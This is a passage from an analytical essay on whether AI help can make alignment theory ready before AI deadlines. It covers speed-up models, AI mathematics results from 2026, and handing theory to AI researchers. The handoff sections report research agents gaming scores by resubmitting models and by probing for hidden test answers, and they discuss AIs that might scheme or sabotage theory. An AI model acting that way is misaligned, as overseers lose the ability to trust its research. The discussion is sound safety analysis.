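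That weakness matters especially for agent foundations if the field mainly needs people who start from different assumptions. A thousand copies of one model might all follow the same approach and take far longer to finish a search that ten teams with different approaches could finish in three years. Trammell expects that developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones.

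Proof-checking software already lets mathematicians who don't know each other work on different parts of a theorem at the same time, without checking one another's proofs. But somebody must first state the theorem and break it into parts, and in much of agent foundations, researchers are still looking for the right statements.

To measure the limits of adding researchers, Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model called NanoGPT cheaper to train, and comparing their progress over a fixed period. At some group size, extra agents would mostly duplicate work or get in one another's way. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much larger a group could get before that happened. The underlying paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, also suggests studying past improvements to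 NanoGPT. If these work independently of each other, people could have discovered them all at once, but if some are useful only after others, people probably had to find them in sequence.

Either study would be better evidence about AI development than about alignment theory. NanoGPT gives every agent a score within hours, but nobody has a way to score a definition of agency. A comparable test for theory would need a conceptual problem whose answer isn't already in the models' training data, and judges who could recognise a good answer.

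### The deadline may move too

AI that speeds up theorists will also speed up the people building more powerful AI. If the theory and the deadline both arrive three times sooner, the theory is no more likely to be ready in time. Ord thinks AI-driven AI research would probably speed up capabilities more than safety research or society's ability to respond.

What counts is relative speed. If theory needs *L* years and the deadline is *D* years away without AI's help, and AI makes theory *a* times faster and AI development *c* times faster, theory is in time when

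*L*/*a* < *D*/*c*.

Suppose *L* is 17 and *D* is 12. If AI development doesn't accelerate, theory has to go about 1.4 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, AI must then do a third of the work ten times faster. If AI development goes twice as fast (Lifland and colleagues calculated 1.7 times for Anthropic), theory has to go 2.8 times as fast, and AI must do 72% of the work ten times faster.

Forecasts such as Lifland's already include the acceleration that AI is expected to bring, so shortening a deadline based on them to allow for that acceleration would count it twice. The speed-up and the deadline are still linked. If AI can do most of a theorist's work in 2027, the deadline is probably close, and if the deadline turns out to be 2056, that help may be many years away.

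A simple way to allow for this is to assume that AI starts helping halfway to each deadline. For the narrow range of lags, the chances in the table then fall from 50% to 39% if AI accelerates 60% of the work, and from 55% to 50% if it accelerates 90%. Both reduced chances are still well above the 25% for theory without AI, because the later deadlines leave years to use it.

Ord fears that AI will speed up capabilities research much more than alignment theory. Whether it does depends on which field has more delays that can't be avoided. Ord notes that every round of AI improvement takes time, from seconds for rewriting the software around a model to decades for a new way of making chips, and he doubts that these times can shrink to zero. Training runs contain long sequences of computation that extra chips can't speed up, while a theorist doesn't have to wait for a training run. But AI developers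 can measure most improvements immediately, and they have far more money. Theory has the advantage only if AI can both do the conceptual steps and convince people that it has done them correctly.

Companies can also divert some of their AI researchers from capabilities to other work, such as safety. In the model in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), diverting a constant share delays runaway growth but doesn't prevent it. With λ at ¾, diverting half the AI workforce would stretch a three-year wait for runaway growth to about five years. Turning runaway growth into ordinary exponential growth requires the diverted share to rise as AI improves, reaching 47% when AI is ten times as capable as today and 85% when it is a thousand times as capable.

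The proposition covers only the growth of capabilities, not how much safety research the diverted systems would achieve. If alignment theory is as serial as Soares thinks, most of those systems would have little to do on the longest chains of sequential steps. The two-year delay would then help theory more than their labour would, provided that competitors slowed down too.

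## What AI systems have done for theoretical research so far

The calculations so far used made-up speed-up factors. Mathematics is the best place to look for a real one, because alignment theory also depends on definitions and proofs, and because AI systems solved many open mathematical problems in 2026. These results don't give a single factor for all theoretical work, because AI has sped up proving results far more than choosing definitions and questions, checking and understanding proofs, or turning results into something engineers can use.

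### Solving problems that people have already stated

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 Tier 4 problems, or 13%. GPT-5.4 Pro later solved 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% in September 2026, according to OpenAI's own announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

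OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions, so it could in principle have trained its models on them. GPT-5.4 Pro's scores show no sign of this. It solved 55% of the problems that Epoch AI had withheld from OpenAI and 25% of those OpenAI could see, though with so few problems the difference may be due to chance. Astra missed so few problems that it almost certainly solved most of the withheld ones too.

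A high score on FrontierMath shows only that AI can solve problems some mathematician has already solved. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tested AI on problems that nobody had solved. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website of questions posed by Paul Erdős, one of the most prolific mathematicians of the twentieth century. From the 652 problems still open, Bloom selected 68 conjectures that he thought especially difficult and interesting. Anyone who settled one of them could expect to publish the result in a leading journal.

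Each of five AI models got one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 of computing and 72 hours. The models had no internet access and no human help, but they could search 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. To succeed, a model had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The design was partly a response to the mathematician Terence Tao, who had complained that people announce AI's successes in mathematics but not its failures.

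A pre-release version of Astra settled two of the 68 conjectures, and the other four models settled none. Astra disproved a conjecture about infinite graphs in 15 hours for $218, and proved one about prime factors in 16 hours for $247. With bigger budgets and repeated attempts, it settled three more, but these attempts cost over $220,000 in total, compared with about $20,000 for the original test.

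The repeated attempts show that the help is uneven. Astra settled the first two conjectures in ten out of ten attempts. Adamczewski and Bloom recorded 172 completed attempts on 56 of the conjectures it never settled, and all 172 failed. A theorist with a problem like these would usually get an answer within a day or not at all. Requiring Lean probably lowers the scores somewhat, since a model can find a correct argument and still fail to formalize it.

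By 29 October, people and AI systems had already solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from 722 manuscripts that OpenAI published on 6 October, written by a model it hasn't made public. Outsiders therefore can't repeat the work under a fixed budget, so the 17 solutions aren't comparable with Astra's two.

International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that, by OpenAI's own account, the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, in 372 groups of related papers. If each group answers one problem, the model solved about 9% of them. The true rate could be higher if OpenAI left out solutions it thought too minor, or lower if some of the published ones are wrong. The company also claims that the average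 result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

Success rates of 3% or 9% on famous open problems probably understate how useful AI can be to a working theorist, who mostly needs smaller, intermediate results. The First Proof project came closer to testing this, with ten problems that mathematicians had solved in their own research and whose short proofs they had never published. Four AI systems attempted the problems in the spring of 2026, and Adamczewski and Bloom report that expert referees gave at least one passing grade on seven of the ten.

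These rates imply a rough speed-up factor for proving. If AI settles a share *p* of a theorist's stated problems almost at once and doesn't help with the rest, the proving goes 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast. A share of 3% gives a factor of 1.03, 25% gives 1.3, and the 70% from First Proof gives 3.3. This assumes that the problems are about equally long and that nobody loses time on wrong proofs. First Proof's ten problems are also a small sample, and the systems that attempted them are older than Astra.

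### Why the factor isn't far larger

Some of the problems AI solved in 2026 had been open for decades, and the solutions took hours. The ratio of those times, in the tens of thousands, is a misleading measure of the speed-up, because mathematicians don't work on an open problem continuously and part of the delay is usually a wait for ideas from elsewhere.

One of the best-documented cases is a result on the soficity problem, a question in group theory. It is one of ten results by an early version of Astra that OpenAI announced in August. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the model found all ten solutions with about $2,000 worth of computing. But according to Scientific American, the key step in the soficity result combined ideas from two earlier papers, published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the result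 "creative and at the same time elementary." Another mathematician, Fournier-Facio, argued that the two papers show people had not been stuck on the problem.

The same pattern may hold for the local smoothing conjecture, which describes how far waves can stay concentrated. Christopher Sogge posed it in 1991, and Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved it for two dimensions in 2019. In 2025 Wang and Joshua Zahl proved a closely related conjecture in three dimensions. Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* reports OpenAI's claim that its model proved local smoothing in every dimension in October 2026. If the proof builds on the earlier ones, the same model could not have found it so easily in 2010.

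AI seems to be very good at shortening the delay between when the necessary ideas exist and when someone combines them. That delay is part of the historical lag, and in a large field it can last for years because nobody has read everything. Agent foundations is a young field with a small literature, so it probably has fewer finished results left to combine. But it can borrow from the rest of mathematics, and a model trained on all of it may find a useful theorem that no alignment theorist knows.

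AI sometimes produces new ideas. Quanta Magazine describes an earlier solution that drew on a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem, and within days related techniques solved other important problems. Human mathematicians also make most of their progress by recombining what they know. Adamczewski and Bloom think that a solution to any of their 68 conjectures would very probably contain important new ideas, but they add that experts have only begun to study the ones Astra found.

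How much people contributed is also unclear in some of the most famous cases. On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the smooth flow of a fluid can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that the question had been open for roughly 90 years. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the company used 10,000 AI agents directed by its mathematicians. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies. Until the dispute is settled, the result is poor evidence for what AI can do starting from scratch.

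### Checking and understanding the proofs

AI has made it much faster to put proofs into a form that a computer can check. Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, in 1998, and he and his colleagues finished a computer-checkable version in 2014. OpenAI says its model found the local smoothing proof on 18 October 2026 and had a version in Lean, a proof-checking language, the next day. It reports the same one-day gap for another October result, a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how slow any algorithm for certain logic problems must be.

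Most of the 722 manuscripts still have no Lean proof of their main results. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November that about 42% of the main results had one. OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data and admits that those without a Lean proof could contain errors. An independent panel of mathematicians that it consulted has not endorsed the findings.

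Readers found mistakes almost at once. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on it. The company has revised 14 more. These 17 are about 2% of the total, but the true error rate could be much higher, since experts need a long time to read hundreds of papers closely. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

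A Lean proof shows that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but it doesn't help anyone understand why. In early October, Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team showed that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes doesn't match the argument in the accompanying paper. Hansen believes the Lean proof does solve the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The Hindustan Times article *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes the episode and also reports complaints from leading mathematicians that AI companies are flooding the field with papers people can barely read.

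Mathematicians have reacted very differently to the October manuscripts. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told Scientific American that some of them were AI rubbish, and that he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. But Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the papers he looked at cited other people's work better than usual.

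People still take about as long to check a proof as they ever did. Two or three specialists had to grade each of the 39 submissions to First Proof, so the organisers' thirty referees had to write at least 78 reviews for ten problems with short proofs. OpenAI also claims to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically sound. That proof is 1,147 pages long, and a committee of five physicists wants to be convinced it is correct before releasing it.

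Alignment theory depends more on understanding than most of mathematics does. A number theorist may be satisfied to know that a conjecture is true, but an engineer who wants to rely on a theorem about an AI system has to know what the theorem assumes and whether those assumptions hold for the system she is building. Lean can't check whether they hold, because that depends on the real system and not on the proof.

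### Choosing definitions and questions

All the benchmarks described so far start with a problem that a person has written down. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their test measures how well AI solves problems, not how well it finds them. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says discovering the statements of crucial lemmas is often much harder in his own work than proving them.

Differential privacy shows how much can depend on this step. In 1977 nobody could have given Dalenius's goal to a system like Astra as a conjecture to prove or disprove in Lean, because the right mathematical definition didn't come until 2006. Before then, a very fast prover could have helped only by testing candidate definitions, and afterwards it would have saved little time. Much of agent foundations still lacks the right mathematical definitions.

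There is a little evidence that AI can choose its own research questions. Several mathematicians told Scientific American they suspected that the model itself had posed some of the questions in the October manuscripts. They doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of these questions, which were very specific or went against what experts believed. According to Infobae, OpenAI did not answer when the magazine asked. If the suspicion is right, AI can already find questions that interest specialists in established fields. A further step would be to find a definition that a new field can build on, such as what it means for one system to be an agent inside a larger one.

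AI can indirectly speed up the search for definitions by quickly showing that a bad one fails. Several of the year's best-known results were disproofs. In July, Alpöge presented a counterexample to the three-dimensional Jacobian conjecture, an old claim about when polynomial maps can be reversed, and said he had found it with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A theorist who proposes a definition of agency can similarly ask an AI system for an absurd case that satisfies it.

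AI could greatly speed up the search for good definitions just by testing them faster. Suppose a theorist needs three months to think of a definition and nine months to find out that it doesn't work. Ten attempts take ten years. If AI cuts the testing to one month, ten attempts take three years and four months, a third of the time, even if AI contributes no definitions. This works only for definitions precise enough to test. A definition can also pass every mathematical test and still describe something nobody needs, as a theory of the ether might have done.

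Experiments on AI research itself are less encouraging. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers and asked the original authors to judge the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a success rate, but they suggest that an agent can carry out every technical step of a project and still not produce research that a specialist would accept. This is a bigger problem in theoretical research, where a failed experiment can't reveal the mistake.

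### Turning results into working systems

The mathematical results of 2026 are too recent to show how quickly a theorem proved by AI reaches engineering practice. The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis shows why it may take a while. Hundreds of papers rely on the hypothesis, in fields from database management to computational biology. But Dir.bg notes that even if the disproof holds up, it doesn't automatically give programmers a faster algorithm for practical tasks in these fields. Someone still has to work out what the result implies for each task.

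The best evidence about engineering comes from AI companies' own work. Anthropic has reported no sustained doubling in the speed of its research and development, which fits Lifland and colleagues' factor of 1.7. A 1.7-fold speedup is large, but far smaller than the speedup in proving some theorems. It also covers a company's progress as a whole, including experiments that need a lot of computing power. A small team might go faster if it only had to build a known method into existing software, but it might not if it had to replace the design of a leading model, as some theories would require.

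Naam's objection that benchmarks favour tidy tasks applies here too. Settling a conjecture stated in Lean is about as tidy as a task can be, unlike fitting a theorem to a working AI system.

### A rough factor for alignment theory

No one seems to have published a measurement of how much AI has sped up alignment theory, and none of the famous results of 2026 is a theorem about alignment. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that AI is dramatically changing how people do mathematics. Alignment theorists who use the same systems may well have noticed a change in their own work, but the size of a speedup can't be calculated from impressions like Alon's.

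A rough estimate is still possible if each part of the work gets its own speed-up factor. The table divides a 17-year lag into four parts. This division is invented, and it would differ in a field with harder proofs or easier definitions. The factor for proving comes from First Proof, and the factor for engineering comes from Lifland and colleagues' calculation for Anthropic. The other two parts get no speed-up because no measurement justifies one.

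| Part of the work | Without AI | Assumed effect of AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding definitions and questions | 5 years | None | 5 years |
| Proving results | 4 years | Does 70% almost at once | 1.2 years |
| Checking and understanding | 1 year | None | 1 year |
| Engineering and adoption | 7 years | 1.7 times as fast | 4.1 years |
| Total | 17 years | | 11.3 years |

The whole lag shrinks by a factor of 1.5. If the deadline is 12 years away, and that forecast already accounts for AI speeding up AI developers, the theory would be ready with less than a year to spare. But if the forecast assumed developers worked without AI's help, and that help makes them 1.7 times as fast, the deadline is about 7 years away and the theory would be about 4 years late.

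Even if AI could do all the proving instantly, the total would fall only from 11.3 years to 10.1. If quick counterexamples made the search for definitions three times as fast, as in the earlier example, the total would fall to 8 years, about one year too late for the nearer deadline. A new record on a benchmark of already stated problems is therefore weak evidence that alignment theory will be ready in time. A theorist's report that AI had helped her abandon three bad definitions in a month would be stronger evidence, if others in the field could confirm it.

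These figures also favour theories that already have their definitions. Such a theory would skip the first row of the table, leaving 12 years of work without AI and 6.3 years with it, which is soon enough for either deadline. Infra-Bayesianism has a precise mathematical framework and may be partly in this position. When researchers are still looking for a theory's basic concepts, most of AI's measured progress applies to work they haven't reached yet.

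## Handing unfinished theory to AI researchers

Theorists who can't finish their work before the deadline may be able to leave it to AI systems that can. An unfinished theory could therefore be useful even if, as premise 4 of the reversed argument holds, theory has little value when it arrives after the deadline.

### Nesov's argument

Vladimir Nesov made this case in April 2025, in *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research*. His reasoning has four steps.

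1. AI systems will do much of the later alignment research, at first as assistants and then on their own.
2. Somebody has to choose what they work on. If people don't, the choice falls to the AI's own judgement.
3. People can direct AI better along a line of research they already partly understand, so even a hopelessly incomplete theory makes a better instruction than none.
4. Research that people alone couldn't make practical for decades can therefore deserve priority now, even if AI takes over research soon.

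Nesov was thinking particularly of agent foundations and decision theory. He thought work on looking inside language models, or on restraining untrusted ones, was more likely to be useful soon anyway.

Kidd and Tsvi value slow research because AI may come late, but Nesov's argument also works if AI comes early. The argument requires a period when AI can already do theoretical research and people can still correct it. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), expects such a period because any AI able to escape human control could probably also do alignment research as well as the best people. He is less confident that the period will be long enough.

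### How much time earlier work saves

If theorists spend three years on a theory and AI then takes over at ten times their speed, their work saves 3.6 months, the time AI would have needed to do it. If AI works a hundred times as fast, their work saves about 11 days. In general, *H* years of human progress save *H*/*a* years if AI later works *a* times as fast.

The earlier estimate put the chance of AI that humans can no longer correct arriving at about 4% a year between 2029 and 2032. If the theory would be finished in that period, finishing it 3.6 months earlier would raise its chance of being ready in time by a little over one percentage point. Finishing it the full three years earlier would raise that chance by about 12 percentage points.

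The saving is larger if people do the work that AI speeds up least. At the rough speedups estimated from AI's record so far, three years of proving theorems would save 11 months, while three years of finding definitions would save all three years. Theorists planning a handoff should therefore leave routine proofs for later. Nikola Jurkovic, commenting on Nesov's post, similarly advised delaying projects that need a lot of engineering until engineering takes little effort.

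But an AI system that can finish agent foundations must be good at finding definitions, so a human head start on definitions also shrinks. The amount of work people have done is then a weak reason to do it early. Nesov's argument depends mainly on whether human work helps AI choose a better direction or helps people check what AI produces.

### Whether human direction improves AI research

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, partly tests the third step of the argument. Teams of nine Claude agents worked on the open problem of training a strong model well using only a weaker model's supervision, which resembles the problem of people supervising AI smarter than themselves. Each agent in one team received a different, loosely worded research direction, while the agents in the other team chose their own and soon converged on a few approaches. The team with assigned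 directions improved faster and finished with a better result.

More detailed instructions didn't help. In preliminary trials, agents did much worse when they had to work from a pool of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance, partly because many of the ideas sounded principled but failed in practice. A fixed workflow also hurt the agents' performance.

This supports Nesov less than it seems, because the directions helped mainly by spreading the agents out. Someone could write nine vague directions in an afternoon, without first doing three years of theory.

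Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used a newer model and ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety. In thirty runs the agents started from one of these ideas, and in another thirty they chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. But both could read the same survey of published research, so the comparison doesn't show that the agents could do without human ideas. In a single run without the survey, the agents achieved 21% of the possible improvement instead of 29%, a difference that may be due to chance. If it is real, published research helps AI even where a starting idea from a person doesn't, which fits Nesov's description of human research as data for the AI research that follows.

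On their own, AI systems make different research decisions from people. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) compared AI-generated ideas with the human research they were meant to reconstruct. The ideas fully matched 24% of the checklist items about the research problem, but only 5% in each of the other categories. A written record of human decisions would therefore give AI information it wouldn't come up with by itself. The comparison doesn't show that the human decisions were better.

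All three studies concern machine learning, where an experiment can show that a direction was bad. Nobody seems to have run a similar test on agent foundations. Even in machine learning, human direction may not be useful for long. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), that providing direction was the only meaningful role people had in Wen and colleagues' research, and that the real question was when AI would be able to propose directions effectively.

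### Whether a wrong theory would mislead AI

Charbel-Raphaël, another reader of *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, agreed that half a paper on decision theory is probably better than nothing. But he guessed that short timelines still make such research about ten times less useful, and that researchers would do more good working on experimental safety or policy. He also noted that theorists have an obvious motive to believe Nesov's argument.

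He gave no calculation for the factor of ten. In the earlier worked example, new theory had an 8% chance of being ready in time without any handoff, which is a twelvefold reduction. His figure therefore implies that the handoff would help very little.

Suppose that in the cases where people alone would be too late, there is a 25% chance that AI completes a sound theory in time and people recognise that it is right. In that example, the multiple that would justify funding theory falls from 22 to about 6. But a funder should count only what human work adds. If AI starting from nothing would have succeeded in 20% of those cases, human work adds 5 percentage points, and the multiple is about 14. These probabilities are invented, but they show that a handoff can look promising even when the case for funding it is weak.

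Charbel-Raphaël also worried that today's agent foundations may be misguided, and that handing it to AI researchers could then entrench bad ideas. Some evidence supports this worry. When Chen and colleagues' agents tried to stop a model from agreeing with users' mistakes, 98% of their methods followed one approach from the existing literature. On two other problems, the agents switched approaches after another scored better, but AI agents working on agent foundations would have no such scores to guide them. *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (2026) reports that an AI system that designs algorithms often responded to flaws found by reviewers with a local repair rather than a more original change of direction.

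Withholding the theory wouldn't remove the danger, because most writing on agent foundations is public and future models will probably have been trained on it. Theorists can still decide how clearly they explain the theory's weaknesses. Charbel-Raphaël himself suggested giving AI less but better guidance, perhaps about methods or checking.

### Who will put AI to work on the theory

Jurkovic pointed out that a handoff fails if nobody tells AI to continue the work. If the leaders of AI companies don't respect a line of theory, their AI researchers probably won't pursue it. He concluded that theorists should concentrate on building credibility and a widely accepted account of how their work reduces risk. Good relations with the companies would also make theorists more likely to be hired to supervise AI researchers.

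The alignment researcher John Wentworth replied that company leaders would hardly matter. He argued that no company keeps the best models to itself for long, and that outsiders can direct AI research themselves if even one company sells access. He thought theorists should therefore learn to use AI researchers well instead of trying to persuade executives. Lucas Teixeira objected that companies would keep most of their computing power for their own research once AI could do it, and that theory has to advance faster than capabilities, not just faster than it does now. Wentworth doubted that computing power would be what limits alignment research.

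The costs so far support Wentworth's view. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour for each agent, and Astra settled two open mathematical conjectures for less than $250 each. At those prices, a modest grant could pay for a great deal of theoretical work by AI, since theorists don't need to train large models.

Access is a more serious problem, because outsiders can hand theory to a good model but perhaps not to the best one. Thane Ruthenis suggested that companies might stop selling their strongest models, for example because the models could be used in cyberattacks, or might sell them only to large and wealthy customers. Something like this had begun by autumn 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both had models they hadn't released. If progress accelerates, a model 90 days behind the best could be far less capable.

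Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days could help, because companies could still use a new model for safety work during it. An AI theorist working at ten times human speed could do 20 to 30 months of human work in that time. The company would still have to choose to spend the time on theory, so theorists would need the credibility that Jurkovic recommends.

### Why a proof is easier to check than a definition

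A program that checks Lean proofs only applies fixed rules to each step, so the result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or why. If the program accepts a proof, and the theorem is the one people meant to state, they can use the proof even if it came from an AI system they don't trust at all.

There are no such rules for definitions, because a definition has to match an idea outside the mathematics. Suppose an AI system defines an agent as anything whose behaviour maximises some utility function, which is a rule that scores possible outcomes. The system could prove many theorems from this definition, and Lean would accept them. But any behaviour fits the definition. Even a rock counts as an agent, under a utility function that gives a score of 1 to whatever the rock does and 0 to everything else. People reject this definition because they already know that a rock isn't an agent. They don't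 agree on whether a company or an ant colony is one, so nobody can settle those cases by running a program.

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. The easiest kind to evaluate improves a number, such as a benchmark score. People evaluate what he calls normal science through experiments or mathematics, and conceptual research only by thinking and arguing about it. Einstein's relativity counts as normal science because others could check its mathematics and predictions, whereas attempts to formalize agency are conceptual. Carlsmith thinks humanity has a fairly weak record of judging conceptual work, and notes that people disagree about which existing alignment research is good.

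*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that people may be worse at judging such work when AI has produced it. Training teaches AI to write what reviewers approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be ones that reviewers miss. The errors may also be unlike any a person would make. Adding AI reviewers helps less than adding independent ones would, because copies of a model share its blind spots. If ten reviewers each had a 50% chance of noticing an error, all ten would miss it about one time in a thousand if they were independent, but half the time if they were copies that think exactly alike.

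Better tests would therefore be valuable however fast AI works, even though faster AI reduces the value of a three-year head start. Suppose one AI-written theory in ten is right, and a test always passes the right ones. If it also passes half of the wrong ones, a theory that passes has only an 18% chance of being right. If it passes one wrong theory in ten, the chance is 53%, and if it passes one in a hundred, 92%. Wen and colleagues similarly think the bottleneck in experimental work is moving from having and trying ideas to designing evaluations.

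Carlsmith would automate experimental alignment research first and use it to improve how people judge conceptual work. For example, physicists who don't know string theory could try to reproduce recent string theory results with help from AI that hasn't seen the answers. If a method of debate or step-by-step checking led them to the right results, it might also work for alignment theory. Bowkis and colleagues are less hopeful. They point out that breaking a hard judgement into parts still leaves some parts that need judgement, and that people must then combine conclusions that may share the same mistake. Even if Carlsmith's plan works, agent foundations would be among the last subjects people could safely hand over, so AI would have the least time left to work on it.

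### When the AI itself can't be trusted

Another commenter on *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Haiku, objected that the AI Nesov wants to use will be misaligned. It might scheme (covertly pursue a goal of its own) and sabotage the theory or hold back good ideas. Anthropic researchers think these threats are worth addressing soon, because AI systems may start running important alignment projects by themselves in just a couple of years.

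Wentworth thinks disaster is more likely to come through "slop", research that looks plausible but is wrong. Abram Demski finds this believable in *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025). *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do* summarises a related objection from Wentworth and Yudkowsky as "garbage-in, garbage-out". People want AI's help because they don't know how to do the research, so they may train it to repeat their own mistakes. They only have to grade the research rather than produce it, but that advantage may be small.

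AI agents doing research already cheat occasionally. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score. Some of Wen and colleagues' agents worked out hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. The researchers hadn't predicted any of the tricks their agents used. They found these tricks in a task with a clear measure of success, and a misleading definition of agency would be harder to catch.

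Carlsmith replies that people can sometimes get useful work from a scheming AI if they can check the work rigorously and prevent the AI from doing harm in other ways. He finds the idea frightening and would use it only as a temporary measure. This approach suits proofs much better than definitions. If people let an untrusted AI prove theorems but choose every definition themselves, they must still do the part of the work that AI has sped up least.

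People could stay involved after a handoff by reviewing each result as AI continues the theory and stepping in when they see a problem. How well this works depends on how many mistakes the reviewers notice. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* proposes testing this by giving safety researchers AI output with planted flaws and seeing whether they find them. Its author now thinks the design mostly wouldn't work as it stands, but that something similar might be worth trying.

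### What to leave for AI researchers

A research programme ready to hand over contains stated problems, tests of success, known failures and the reasons for each definition. Privacy research in 2003, three years before anyone defined differential privacy, shows what each of these would look like.

The problem was to publish useful statistics about a group without exposing any of its members. Stating a problem this way leaves an AI free to choose its own approach, and Wen and colleagues' results suggest this works better than giving it a detailed plan. Chen and colleagues also gave their agents a short briefing, which described the behaviour to fix, named the benchmarks, gave the model's starting score on each, and listed the rules.

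For privacy, the tests of success could have included that simple counts stay fairly accurate and that the protection holds whatever else an attacker knows. A mathematician can turn requirements like these into theorems, so a computer can check part of the case for a definition, though not all of it. For agent foundations, the tests might include a list of systems that any definition of an agent must cover or exclude. Theorists should write the tests before they see the AI's answers, so that a persuasive answer doesn't influence the standard. Chen and colleagues applied the same rule to their agents, which had to describe each method in a short paper before seeing its results.

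By 2003, privacy researchers knew that removing names from data wasn't enough, since Latanya Sweeney had identified the medical records of the governor of Massachusetts by matching them with a list of voters. They also knew that giving too many accurate answers about a dataset wasn't safe, as Dinur and Nissim had just shown. But researchers seldom publish their dead ends, as Wen and colleagues point out, so AI can't learn about most of them from the literature. Writing down why an approach failed takes far less time than developing a new one, and it can save AI from repeating the attempt.

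The reasons for a definition matter most when the definition turns out to be wrong. Dalenius's definition of privacy required a database to reveal nothing new about anyone, which is impossible. If you know that a woman is two inches shorter than average, publishing the average height reveals hers, even if she isn't in the database. An AI system given only this definition might have proved it impossible and stopped. If it had also been told that the aim was to protect people from harm caused by taking part, it could have looked for a definition like differential privacy, which compares the results with and without one person's record.

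Theorists can test a handoff before they depend on it. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving AI agents the notes, code and meeting records of a completed project and measuring how well they continue it compared with how well people do. The project has to be recent enough that the model didn't learn the outcome in training. A theorist could also give the same unfinished problem to two groups of agents, one with her notes and one without, and ask a colleague to judge the results without knowing which group had the notes. If the colleague sees no difference, the notes need more work, or the theory wasn't giving AI much help.

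## Choosing a narrower goal for theory

Theorists who would rather finish something themselves than leave it to AI can aim for less. Dwork and her colleagues did this with differential privacy, which covers only the effect of one person's record and doesn't say what privacy is in general.

Choosing a narrower goal can greatly improve the odds that theory is ready in time. Given the deadlines estimated earlier, a result that developers can use within three years has about a 67% chance of being ready in time, compared with 26% for a new general theory. If both are equally likely to succeed, the narrower result has the higher expected value as long as it is worth at least two-fifths as much as the general theory.

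### What theorists can narrow

A complete theory of alignment would guarantee that any capable agent keeps pursuing the goal its developers intended. Theorists can narrow this aim in four ways.

- They can cover fewer systems, such as neural networks trained by gradient descent.
- They can guarantee a smaller property, such as correct answers to yes-or-no questions.
- They can weaken the guarantee, so that it holds on average, or only after enough training.
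- They can change what the result is for, and help developers choose between two training methods instead of certifying a finished system.

Changing how theory is used lowers the standard of proof the most, because a wrong recommendation may lead only to a failed experiment, while a wrong certificate could do far more harm. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of Resolution, a nonprofit founded in 2026 to work on alignment theory, wants to use theory to make recommendations. In June 2026 he said on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that he hopes to be able to tell AI companies that a particular obstacle defeats one algorithm but not another, and to support the claim with a proof or a small experiment. The companies would then try the better algorithm on their own models.

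### AI debate

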